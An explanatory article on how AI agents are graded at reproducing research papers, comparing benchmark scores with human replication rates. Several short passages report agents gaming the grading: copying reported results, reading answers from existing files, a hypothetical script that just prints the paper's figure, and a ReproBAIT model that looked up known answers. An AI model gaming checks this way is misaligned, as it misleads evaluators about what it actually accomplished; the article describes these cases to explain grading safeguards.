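# What large replication projects teach about grading AI systems on reproducing research

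## What does it mean to reproduce a paper, and what goes into a grade?

Reproducing a published paper means obtaining its results again, usually from the original data. Researchers reproduce one another's work to catch errors. In recent years, several groups have also used reproduction to test AI systems. A system receives a paper and some of the materials behind it, tries to recover the results, and gets a score, which readers can take as a sign of how well the system might do its own research. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an early test of this kind, describes reproduction as a necessary step towards AI systems that conduct novel research.

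A hypothetical paper surveys 3,000 employees to see whether people who take evening classes are happier at work. It uses regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors fixed, and reports a coefficient of 0.18, meaning that each additional weekly class is associated with a satisfaction score 0.18 points higher. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of employees to the next, is 0.06.

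If a colleague applies the same analysis to the same 3,000 responses and gets 0.18, she has reproduced the result. Suppose she then makes a different but equally defensible choice, such as leaving out part-time staff, and the coefficient drops to 0.11. The result is still reproducible, but its robustness is in some doubt. If she surveys 3,000 new employees and gets 0.07 with a standard error of 0.06, the estimate is too close to zero to rule out chance, and the claim has failed a test of replicability.

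The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) makes the same distinctions. Reproducibility involves the same question, data and analysis. Robustness involves the same data but justifiable alternative analyses, and replicability requires independent data. A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the 0.18 comes from a coding mistake, for example, rerunning the same code will still reproduce it. The tests also require different standards of agreement. As Schmalz (2025) points out in a blog post, a reproduction should give identical results, whereas replications will differ somewhat through sampling error alone.

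People don't always use these terms as defined. Schmalz notes that the 2015 psychology paper that arguably began the debate had "reproducibility" in its title but measured replicability, and the Center for Open Science concedes the same about its own "Reproducibility Projects". In machine learning, "replication" often means writing new code from a paper's description, without the authors' code. A clearer name for this is re-implementation, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a form of reproducibility because the data stay the same. Re-implementation is harder than it sounds because papers can leave out necessary details, a problem called underspecification. For example, someone who re-implements the invented paper might get 0.16 because the authors never mentioned what they did with 200 people who left the income question blank.

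### Four tasks for AI systems

The systems that take these tests are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, for instance to open a data file. A program runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of time. The software that manages the loop and supplies the tools is called the scaffold. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a re-examination of CORE-Bench, the same model scored about 44 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another, so a score describes a model and a scaffold together. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this problem by running every model in the same minimal loop, because they reasoned that an elaborate scaffold would favour the models it was tuned for.

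Agents get the most help when they only have to run the authors' code. Siegel and colleagues took 90 papers from CodeOcean, a site where authors deposit runnable code and data. At the hardest of their three levels, the agent receives a file of instructions but no recipe for setting up the software. It must install the right libraries, find the right command and read an answer from the output, such as a neural network's accuracy at a given point in training. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 54 social-science papers and their replication packages, the data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a paper. They left the usual defects in place, including missing software and file paths that exist only on the original author's computer. For the invented paper, an agent would repair a path, run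 a script and copy down 0.18, without needing to understand the regression.

Re-implementation with the data supplied removes that shortcut. In Kohler and colleagues' set-up, a language model first extracts a description of the methods from the paper and blanks out every number in the results tables. The agent receives the description, the empty tables and the original data, and must write code to fill in the tables. It never sees the paper itself, because in early versions agents that had access to the results often copied them.

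A further step is to rebuild the work from the paper alone. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers, with clarifications from the authors, but barred the agents from looking at the authors' code. The agent has to write all the code itself, plus a single script that regenerates the results on a fresh machine. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the task to fields such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry, where the agent also has to operate specialist simulation software. A simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong physical system.

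Authors differ in what they release, and Salunkhe and colleagues built their benchmark around these differences. They sorted 100 papers from one machine-learning conference into three tiers. "Run" papers come with code, data and the trained model. "Retrain" papers lack the trained model, so the agent must train it again. "Reimplement" papers lack the code but have public datasets. The tiers span the tasks above, from running code to rebuilding a method.

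Testing a claim on new data is a different exercise. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 social and behavioural claims that human teams had already tried to replicate. The agent searches for new data where suitable data exist online. It then writes down its plan and its criterion for success before running the analysis, which is called preregistration. After the analysis, it decides whether the new data meet the criterion. Nguyen and colleagues supply the new data for the later stages so that a failed search does not ruin the rest of the attempt. The correct answer can be that the claim failed. An agent that analysed the new survey of employees, found 0.07 and gave that answer would be correct if the human team had concluded the same.

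### The human projects

People have carried out all of these tasks on a large scale, and their work is the comparison for the AI scores. The largest effort, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to study whether people or machines could predict which findings would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part, drawing claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Separate teams handled reproducibility (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, 2026), robustness (Aczel and colleagues, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026) and replicability (Tyner and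 colleagues, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026).

The Institute for Replication, launched in 2022, began with economics and political science. Its objectives, according to Brodeur's *Institute for Replication* (2024), are to reproduce and replicate research on a large scale and to change norms by working with journal editors and authors. Many of its reproductions come from "replication games", one-day events at which small teams check a paper in their own subfield. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers the first 110 papers.

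The Center for Open Science led the two older projects, one in psychology and one in cancer biology. In psychology, a large group of volunteers repeated 100 published studies with new participants, and in cancer biology, laboratories repeated experiments from prominent papers. The organisers wanted to estimate how often findings in these fields hold up when someone else repeats the work.

### Five choices inside a grade

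Any grader of a reproduction, human or machine, has to make five decisions: which papers to include, which result to reproduce, how closely the results must match, who judges, and how to combine many small judgments into one score for the paper. Changing any of these decisions can turn a pass for the invented paper into a fail.

Researchers choose the papers before any agent starts. Siegel and colleagues admitted only papers whose code they could run successfully themselves, and Kohler and colleagues used 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had rated fully reproducible. Alizadeh and colleagues kept tasks that gave identical results in three manual runs, then added ten that nobody could complete because material was missing. The right response to those ten is to report the problem. Salunkhe and colleagues checked by hand that the materials for each paper were accessible, which is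 a weaker guarantee because accessible code and data can still yield the wrong number. Suppose the invented paper came with an old version of its data file, from which nobody can get 0.18. A set limited to verified papers would exclude it, but without that check it would count as a failure by the agent.

A grade also depends on the target, meaning how much of the paper the agent has to reproduce. Kohler and colleagues compare the agent's tables with the originals cell by cell, and the papers they used average about 300 table cells each. Miske and colleagues mostly tested one key claim per paper, though for some papers they tested several, in one case 37. Salunkhe and colleagues look for the experiment that takes the fewest resources and still supports the paper's central claim. For a paper about a general method for adapting image-and-text models, the target is a single number, an accuracy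 of 79.42% on one set of images. An agent that recovers the headline 0.18 but gets an appendix table of regional results wrong therefore passes if the target is the headline, and may well fail if the target is the whole paper.

Tolerance is how far a reproduced number may be from the reported one and still count as a match. Miske and colleagues used two levels. A claim is precisely reproduced if all its statistics (sample size, coefficient, p-value and so on) match the reported values, and approximately reproduced if they are within 15% of the original, with p-values allowed to differ by up to 0.05. Kohler and colleagues give letter grades: A for a deviation of up to 2%, B up to 20%, C up to 40%, D up to 60%, E for anything larger or for the wrong sign, and F for a missing number. They also count how many coefficients fall within 1.96 standard errors of the original, the usual 95% confidence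 interval. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accept an answer within the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. Most code returns the same number every time, so the range is usually just that number.

Applied to three possible answers for the invented paper, and supposing that its other statistics match, the rules disagree:

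| Rule | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as reported (Miske and colleagues, "precise") | fail | fail | fail |
| Within 15% (Miske and colleagues, "approximate") | pass | fail | fail |
| Letter grade (Kohler and colleagues) | B | C | E |
| Within 1.96 standard errors (Kohler and colleagues) | pass | pass | pass |
| Prediction interval, code that never varies (Siegel and colleagues) | fail | fail | fail |

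The standard-error rule allows larger differences when a paper's estimate is imprecise. It accepts 0.07 as a match for 0.18, although 0.07 counted as a failed replication when it came from new employees. If the invented paper had reported a standard error of 0.01, even 0.16 would fail. The tolerance doesn't have to be the same for every paper. In *PAPERBENCHX*, an expert sets it for each item, and it is hidden from the agent.

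A person or a program then has to apply the rule. A short program can compare two numbers, and Kohler and colleagues rely on one because they consider language models poorly validated as graders. But many requirements are not numbers. Checking whether an agent has correctly implemented a training method requires reading code, and Starace and colleagues found that an expert needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt. They turned to a separate language model as a judge, which receives the paper, one requirement and the most relevant of the agent's files, and returns a pass or a fail. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the agent's final report as unverified claims and trace each number back to the computation that produced it. Suppose an agent abandons the regression and writes a script that just prints 0.18, the figure in the paper. A program that compares numbers would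 pass it. The judge in RECLAIM, if it detects this, has to record a serious violation, which reduces the score to zero.

The last choice is how to combine the items. Siegel and colleagues give credit for a task only if the agent answers every question correctly, and Alizadeh and colleagues count a paper as reproduced only if all its tasks are right. Long papers are harder to pass under such rules. An agent that gets each task right 90% of the time, independently, would complete a four-task paper only about 66% of the time. Miske and colleagues instead give each claim an equal share of its paper, so a paper with three of its four claims reproduced counts as 0.75 of a success. Kohler and colleagues average the cells in each table and then the tables in each paper, so one cell in a table of ten weighs as much as ten cells in a table of a hundred.

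Starace and colleagues use a rubric, a tree of requirements in which each item has a weight and each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it. The overall score is R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is an item's score from 0 to 1 and the weights w add up to 1. An agent can satisfy some items just by writing code that looks right or by running it, so partial work earns credit. A rubric for the invented paper might give three quarters of the weight to the regression and one quarter to a table of averages. Within the regression, a quarter could go to writing the code, a quarter to running it and half to matching 0.18. An agent that writes and runs reasonable code, gets the averages right and misses the coefficient then scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 62.5%, without reproducing the one result the paper is about. *PAPERBENCHX* reports this kind of average alongside a stricter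 figure, the share of tasks that score above 90%.

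## What do current AI systems score on reproducing papers?

In late 2026, the best scores on reproduction benchmarks range from 14% to 100%. Agents do best when they have the authors' code and data. They mostly do much worse when they have to rebuild an experiment from the paper, although some have built versions of published software tools that perform as well as the originals.

### CORE-Bench: from 21% to nearly solved

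Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 code packages on CodeOcean and applied ten filters. The code had to be in Python or R, finish in under 45 minutes and start from a fairly simple command. They chose 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, half for developing agents and half for testing them, and wrote 181 questions about the code's output. The correct answer to each question is whatever the code produces, even if the paper reports a different number. A high score therefore means an agent can run the authors' code, but is little evidence of whether the papers are right.

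Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent receives the finished output and only has to find the answers in it. At the middle level, it receives instructions for setting up the software environment and has to run them. At the hardest level, it has to work without those instructions. In September 2024 the best system was OpenAI's GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues had adapted to the benchmark. It scored 60%, 58% and 21% on the three levels. The drop at the hardest level came largely from problems installing software. Agents would repeatedly try to install the same library until they had spent their budget of $4 per task. Raising the budget to $10 increased the score on the development papers only from 26% to 31%.

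On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. His team had been testing new models in CORE-Agent and publishing the results on a leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. But the older Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent.

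The rest of the improvement came from correcting the grading. Carlini and the team found problems with nine of the 45 test tasks. In some, the prediction interval had no width, so a tiny rounding difference was marked wrong. Other questions had more than one valid reading. One paper's code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, and the team removed that task. After these changes the score was 95%. Few of these problems showed up when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

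Some errors also favoured the agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports, from a review of the agents' logs, 20 tasks in which an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running anything. It also reports 15 tasks with faults such as wrong reference answers. A revised 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1, fixes or removes these tasks and adds new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all 39, and four other systems completed 38. Two OpenAI models also got everything right on a further 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Shortcuts therefore don't explain the high scores. But with only 19 tasks, a perfect result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

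The logs also show that agents do better when they keep the authors' code. An agent succeeded 95% of the time when it found the cause of an error and patched it, compared with 68% when it gave up on the original code and wrote its own. The gap was just as large on the 26 papers where different attempts had used both approaches, so it doesn't seem to arise just because agents start again on the hardest papers.

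CORE-Bench's filters leave out much of what makes reproduction slow in practice, such as code that runs for days. As a partial check, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* gave five people 20 machine-learning and social-science papers that had not passed through those filters. Each person worked on some papers with an agent and on others without one. The agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, and unassisted sessions took about twice as long as assisted ones. These papers had no verified answers, so the experiment measured speed but not accuracy.

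### PaperBenchX: what the 13.98% refers to

In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported a much lower score. *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！* ("ChatGPT has hit a wall"; 允中, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's recent results in mathematics with a "complete reproduction rate" of just 13.98% for the company's GPT-6 Astra model. The figure comes from *PAPERBENCHX*, where a model passes a task if it earns more than 90% of the points in the rubric. GPT-6 Astra passed only 13 of 93 tasks, but it earned 59% of the rubric points on average.

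Each task comes from a different paper. An expert chooses a claim, sets up the specialist software and builds a working reproduction, so at least one person has completed each task with the software the agent will use. Two other experts then review the task. The agent receives the paper, a description of what to reproduce, the software and a time limit of between 4 and 72 hours. It doesn't see the expert's code or the rubric. It can see the paper's numbers, but it gets no credit for copying them. The evaluator deletes all of the agent's output, disconnects the network, reruns the agent's code and grades only the files the rerun creates.

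A typical rubric has 38 items in three groups: modelling, execution and validation. One public task concerns an optical grating, a layered structure that interacts strongly with light at particular wavelengths. Its modelling items include whether the simulated grating has the six layers and the air slots the task specifies. The execution items include whether the rerun produces genuine simulation logs and data. The validation items include whether the energy going in matches the energy coming out, and whether the answer stays the same on a finer grid.

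Agents lose most of their points on validation. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% on modelling, 69% on execution and 53% on validation, and the other nine systems showed the same pattern. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！* ("Reproducing papers, ten models all crash"; 黄, 2026) describes one of GPT-6 Astra's failures, on a task about eight small antennas inside a phone. Both of the model's simulations settled on stable answers, and some of the results met their targets. But the model had written one key dimension into a settings file without applying it to the simulated structure, so it had computed the properties of the wrong antenna.

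The 90% threshold makes the results look worse than the average scores do, but failures are still widespread. The ten systems passed 80 of their 930 attempts. All of those passes came from 22 tasks, and no system passed any of the other 71. Scores varied greatly by field, with an average rubric score of 84% in computational materials science and 34% in radio-frequency filter design. Refusals complicate some comparisons between models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came second with 12 passes, refused 11 tasks, and UniPat AI scored Claude Opus 5's work in its place.

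Strict scoring can't explain the whole gap between PaperBenchX and CORE-Bench scores, because an agent also fails a CORE-Bench task if it gets one question wrong. In CORE-Bench, the authors' code already contains their modeling choices. In PaperBenchX, the agent has to make those choices itself from an incomplete description, and a wrong choice may not cause a visible error.

### Rebuilding biological AI tools

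Developers of AI tools for biology sometimes publish a paper but keep the code private, either to protect a product or to prevent misuse. On 26 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that tested how well this works. The researchers gave agents the training data for three published tools and either each tool's full paper or only the abstract. They withheld the original code and the finished tools, and blocked internet access.

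The researchers scored each agent by how well its version of a tool performed compared with the original, whether or not it followed the method in the paper. If the original scores 50 on a standard measure and the agent's version scores 45, the agent gets 90%. Given the full paper, the best agent matched or beat the originals on the two simpler tools. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex one. One model appeared to match it, but its program looked up known answers instead of generating new ones, so the researchers counted it as a failure.

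These scores are generous in some respects. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best of three attempts, reasoning that someone trying to copy a tool would keep the best version. Agents could also concentrate on the one measure that counted, so a score above 100% doesn't mean they built a better tool overall. The researchers also found moderate evidence that some models remembered parts of the original code from their training, which would make withholding that code a weaker test.

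### The scores side by side

Scores on other tests fall at both ends of the range. In astrophysics, the best models scored under 20% on *ReplicationBench* (2025), which the papers' original authors helped write tasks for. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports twelve runs on four papers in which an agent matched all 158 of its targets. However, the agent drew up its own targets from the claims in each paper, and repeated runs divided the same paper into targets differently.

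| Benchmark | Field | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best system | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CORE-Bench Hard* | Computer science, medicine, social science | Authors' code and data | Every question about the output correct | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 95.5% after manual regrading | December 2025 |
| CORE-Bench v1.1, from *Life After Benchmark Saturation* | Same fields | Authors' code and data | Every question correct | Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent | 100% of 39 tasks | June 2026 |
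| New-fields set, from *Life After Benchmark Saturation* | Engineering, physics, economics, computer science | Authors' code and data | Every question correct | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each in Codex | 100% of 19 tasks | June 2026 |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench, from Alizadeh and colleagues | Social science | Authors' code and data | All of a paper's tasks correct | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 78.0% of papers (93.4% of single tasks) | 2026 |
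| ReproBAIT, from Muthupandiyan and colleagues | AI tools for biology | Training data, plus paper or abstract | Performance relative to the original tool | Claude Opus 5 | At least equal on two of three tools | October 2026 |
| PaperBench | Machine learning | Paper and authors' clarifications | Weighted average over a rubric | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | April 2025 |
| *ReplicationBench* | Astrophysics | Paper, split into tasks | Correct results, faithful to the original method | Best model tested | Under 20% | October 2025 |
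| *PAPERBENCHX* | Engineering, natural sciences, robotics | Paper, task description and specialist software | More than 90% of rubric points | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 13.98% of tasks (average rubric score 59.08%) | October 2026 |

The PaperBench and ReplicationBench scores date from 2025, and current models would probably do better. CORE-Bench scores rose from 21% to 95% in about 15 months. Developers have also started to train models directly on replicating papers. For example, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built a large set of replication tasks and used an automated judge's grades to train an agent.

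Newer models explain only part of the spread in scores, because the same model can score very differently on two benchmarks. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the company's GPT-5.3-Codex completed 97.4% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 but fully reproduced only 35.8% of the papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Both benchmarks supply the original code and data and require every answer to be right. One likely reason for the gap is that CORE-Bench's packages come from CodeOcean and follow a standard format, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues collected the SocSci-Repro-Bench packages from five repositories and left the defects in. On 17.8% of the SocSci-Repro-Bench tasks, the model never got the code to produce an answer.

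Claude Opus 5 shows an even wider gap. It equalled or outperformed the original on two of the three biological tools, but passed only 7 of the 93 tasks in PaperBenchX. A system of roughly constant strength can therefore score anywhere from under 10% to over 90%, and the score means little without a description of the task. Comparing benchmarks can't show which part of the task matters most, because their papers, materials and grading all differ. *From Reproduction to Replication* introduces AutoExperiment, a machine-learning benchmark that allows a cleaner comparison. Its designers delete key functions from a paper's code and ask the agent to write them again. By deleting more of the code, they can turn the same paper from a test of running code into a test of re-implementation.

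## How often do published results fail to reproduce from their own data?

People often fail to reproduce published results, even with the original data. In the largest such study of the social and behavioural sciences, analysts matched every number they compared for just over half of the papers they tested. They did much better when the authors had shared both data and code, and much worse when they had to rebuild the dataset first. An AI agent that fails on a quarter of unchecked papers may therefore be doing no worse than people would.

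### A random sample of 600 papers

The most representative estimate comes from SCORE, a DARPA-funded programme. Miske and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 papers in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. Each paper reported a statistically significant result supporting a claim in its abstract.

The team first searched the papers, online repositories and the authors' websites for data, and emailed the corresponding author if that failed. They obtained data for 144 papers, or 24.0%. For another 38, they couldn't get the authors' dataset but found the source data, from which they could try to rebuild it. Analysts then assessed 143 of these 182 papers.

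Of 143 papers, analysts precisely reproduced 76.6 (53.6%), meaning that every statistic matched. They reproduced 105.0 (73.5%) at least approximately, which allowed differences of up to 15%, or 0.05 for a p-value. A claim failed if even one statistic fell outside those limits. The counts are fractional because some papers had several claims, only some of which reproduced. With a sample this size, the 95% confidence intervals are fairly wide, running from 46% to 61% for precise reproduction and from 66% to 80% for the broader category.

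Not all of the 26.5% of papers that failed both tests have wrong numbers. Miske and colleagues point out that an analyst can make a mistake, stop troubleshooting too soon or use slightly different data or software. The failures also include seven papers that analysts started on but couldn't finish because the materials were too incomplete. On the other hand, when several teams tried to reproduce the same claim, the study kept the result closest to the original.

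### What the authors shared

The study's accepted manuscript breaks down the results by the materials analysts had. The figures below come from that manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from those in the published abstract. It covers 145 assessed papers instead of 143, and reports rates of 52.6% for precise reproduction and 72.1% for at least approximate reproduction.

| What the analysts had | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
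|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data only, so the dataset had to be rebuilt | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

When analysts had data and code, they ran the original code and adapted it if necessary. For 63% of these papers, they had to do little more than run it. When they had only the data, they wrote new code from the description in the paper. This reduced the precise rate by 32 percentage points but the broader rate by only 15. People working from a description often seem to get close to the published number without matching it, probably because papers leave out small analysis decisions.

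Reproducing a result is much harder when analysts must first rebuild the dataset from the source data. Authors drop some cases, combine variables and recode answers before the final analysis, and they may not describe every step. Analysts who had to repeat this work got exact matches for only about one paper in nine.

Only 22 papers came with data but no code, so the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%. Authors who share their code may also be more careful, in which case some of the difference between the groups would remain even if all authors shared their data and code.

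The overall 72% is therefore an average over three different tasks. It rises to about 85% when the rebuilt datasets are excluded. The relevant figure for an AI benchmark is the one for the task its agent faces. An agent that runs the authors' code, as in CORE-Bench, has the easiest of the three tasks. An agent that writes new code for the original data, as in Kohler and colleagues' test, has a task on which people exactly matched the paper less than half the time.

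Results also varied by field. Analysts at least approximately reproduced 83% of political science papers and 73% of economics papers, compared with 65% in the other four fields combined. The gap was wider for precise reproduction, which succeeded for 65% of political science papers, 67% of economics papers and 38% of the rest. Much of the difference between fields could come from the materials available. Of the 37 papers for which the team had only source data, 31 came from the other four fields. If every field had the same success rate with the same kind of data, those four would still reach only about 69% for at least approximate reproduction, close to the actual 65%.

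Journal policies may also affect how often results reproduce. The team obtained data for 16% of papers in journals with no policy on sharing or checking, compared with 66% to 100% in journals with one, depending on the policy. Precise reproduction was also more common in journals with a policy, at 65% to 72% compared with 40%, although Miske and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive.

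More journals have since adopted these policies. Among the 62 in the study, the share that requires data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025, and the share that checks reproducibility before publication rose from 3% to 19%. Papers published today may therefore reproduce more often. In the sample, newer papers were more likely to come with data, but when analysts had the data, they reproduced old and new papers at similar rates.

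### Counting the papers without data

All of these percentages leave out the papers that nobody could test. In Miske and colleagues' manuscript, the rate of at least approximate reproduction is about 72% among papers with data. Adding the papers without data to the denominator lowers it to 17.5%.

The lower figure is better for estimating how many published results an outsider can currently verify. To estimate how often papers report their results accurately, the higher one is a better starting point, since some of the untested papers would presumably have reproduced if their data had been available. However, the lower figure appears to count as failures about 40 papers that had data but that nobody finished assessing. Relying on the higher one means assuming that authors who share data make about as many mistakes as authors who don't, and nobody knows whether that's true.

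In *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021) surveyed 560 papers on how people and animals learn from one another. They recovered data for 30% of them. When the data were usable and the analysis was clear, they estimated a 96% chance that the results would agree with the published findings. Across all 560 papers, they estimated a 23% chance of both recovering the data and reproducing the results. Part of the loss is due to age, since the chance of recovering a paper's data halved about every six years after publication.

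*Push button replication* describes an older check in economics, in which McCullough, McGeary and Harrison examined articles that the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* published between 1996 and 2002. Only 69 of 186 articles met the journal's rule on archiving data, and they could reproduce only 14 of those 69. That is 20% of the papers with a proper archive, or less than 8% of all the papers.

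Most AI benchmarks choose papers whose data are available, so it would be unfair to compare their results with the lower figures. Those figures would be the right comparison for an agent whose job is to check whatever appears in a journal. For about 70% of the papers in the SCORE sample, the team had no data to give to an analyst, and an agent could only report that the data were unavailable.

### Recent papers in economics and political science

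The Institute for Replication's first large study had more favourable results, partly because its papers had much better materials. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* covers 79 economics and 31 political science articles from 12 prestigious journals, published in 2022 and 2023. All 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and most employ a data editor who checks that the code works before publication. Independent teams reproduced the results 85% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, some code or data was missing, or the code crashed or gave inconsistent results.

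The teams didn't count easily fixed defects as failures. If a script pointed to a folder on the author's computer or needed an extra software library, they repaired it. They spent an average of 13 active days on each paper. An agent that stops at the first missing library would fail papers that the teams counted as reproducible.

The 110 articles were not a random sample. Teams usually chose from a short list in their own subfield, and about a quarter said that the time needed to reproduce the results had influenced their choice. The reported rate may therefore be "an optimistic upper bound", in the study's words. In Miske and colleagues' older and broader sample, analysts at least approximately reproduced 73% of the economics papers. With only 33 papers, the confidence interval runs from 58% to 86%, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

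A study's numbers could reproduce even when its analysis was wrong. The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting missing libraries and broken file paths. Some authors had defined a variable wrongly or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. In the worst cases, the data contained many duplicated observations, or the authors had mislabelled who received the treatment for many or even all observations. Not every error affected a paper's conclusions. The true error rate is probably higher than 25%, because many packages lacked the raw data or the code that cleaned it, and the teams couldn't look for errors there.

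These errors are a problem for AI benchmarks because an agent that corrects one may get a different number from the paper's, and a grader that only compares numbers will mark that answer wrong.

Some teams also rewrote analyses from leading journals in different statistical software. Of 23 such attempts, three produced major differences and ten produced minor ones. A benchmark that requires an agent to rewrite an analysis and match the original numbers exactly would count some of these differences as the agent's mistakes.

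The teams then tested robustness by changing the analysis in ways they considered reasonable. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction. Miske and colleagues' manuscript also reports an overall rate of 72%, but for reproducibility, not robustness. Robustness was lowest, at 45%, when teams changed how a study measured its outcome. More experienced teams found lower robustness, which may mean they were better at spotting weak points.

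### Recent papers in one psychology journal

In September 2026, the Institute for Replication reported on a similar project in psychology. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams checked 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025, or 44% of the eligible articles from those years.

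Each team tried to reproduce the results from two starting points. From the authors' final dataset, 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible, 32.8% partly reproducible and 9.0% not reproducible at all. From the raw data, only 28.4% were fully reproducible, and the share that couldn't be reproduced at all rose to 37.3%. (The percentages fit a total of 67 reports, so a few articles with two reports probably count twice.)

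Miske and colleagues found the same pattern when analysts had to rebuild a dataset, but here the two rates come from the same articles, so the gap can't be due to one group of authors being more careful than another. It is partly due to missing files. The final dataset was fully available for 74.6% of articles and the raw data for only 46.3%. If full success was possible only with the complete data, teams succeeded for about 78% of the articles with a complete final dataset and 61% of those with complete raw data. That would cut the gap from 30 percentage points to 17, and the rest would come from missing cleaning code and undocumented decisions.

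Packages with clear documentation were also fully reproducible more often. The teams judged only 16 packages to have a clear README file, which explains what each file does and how to run the code. Of these, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final dataset, compared with 48.3% of packages with an unclear README and 50.0% of those with none. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the groups are small and that authors who write clear instructions may also write better code.

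The teams found coding errors or inconsistencies in the reported statistics in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but about 25% of the articles had at least one problem that could affect an estimate, its statistical significance or its interpretation. Some packages also seemed to have changed after publication, which makes it hard to tell whether the authors used the same files for the paper. If a benchmark is built on such a package, its correct answers could change without anyone noticing.

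An earlier study of the same journal suggests that reproducibility may have improved. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (2020) examined 25 articles from 2014 and 2015 that had earned a badge for sharing their data. The researchers reproduced the numbers they targeted in nine articles (36%) without help, and in another six after contacting the authors, for a total of 60%. The rise from 36% to 58% is weak evidence of a trend because the two projects used different standards and 25 articles is a small sample. For the six articles that required contacting the authors, the missing information existed but wasn't in the paper or the shared files.

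### Machine learning

Many AI benchmarks draw on machine-learning papers, but there is little evidence on how often people can reproduce these papers. The main source, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), is now seven years old. Raff analysed 255 papers whose methods he had tried to implement from their descriptions. He didn't look at the authors' code, even when it was public, because in his view a scientifically sound and complete paper should be enough by itself to implement the method.

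*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, states that attempts to reproduce papers succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Part of this gap may exist because authors who are confident in their results are more willing to answer questions, but some of it probably comes from details the authors hadn't written down. PaperBench gives agents clarifications from the authors, so its conditions are closer to the assisted attempts than to working from the paper alone.

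Raff's 63.5% is a useful first estimate but a poor base rate for the whole field. The 255 papers were ones he had tried to implement, not a random sample, so the result also depends on his interests and skills. The papers predate most research on large language models, which newer benchmarks are likely to include.

Some newer evidence covers papers that come with code. Siegel and colleagues went through the 44 reports submitted to the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an event in which researchers try to reproduce published papers. In 28 cases, data and code were fully available. Siegel and colleagues counted 18 of these reproductions as fully successful and ten as only partly successful. A paper counted as fully reproduced if all its main claims held, even if the numbers differed slightly.

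That is a success rate of 64%, almost the same as Raff's, but the match is a coincidence. Raff worked without the authors' code and the challenge teams had it, so the similar rates don't mean that having the code makes no difference. The challenge reports may also be unrepresentative, since teams that got stuck early might never have submitted one.

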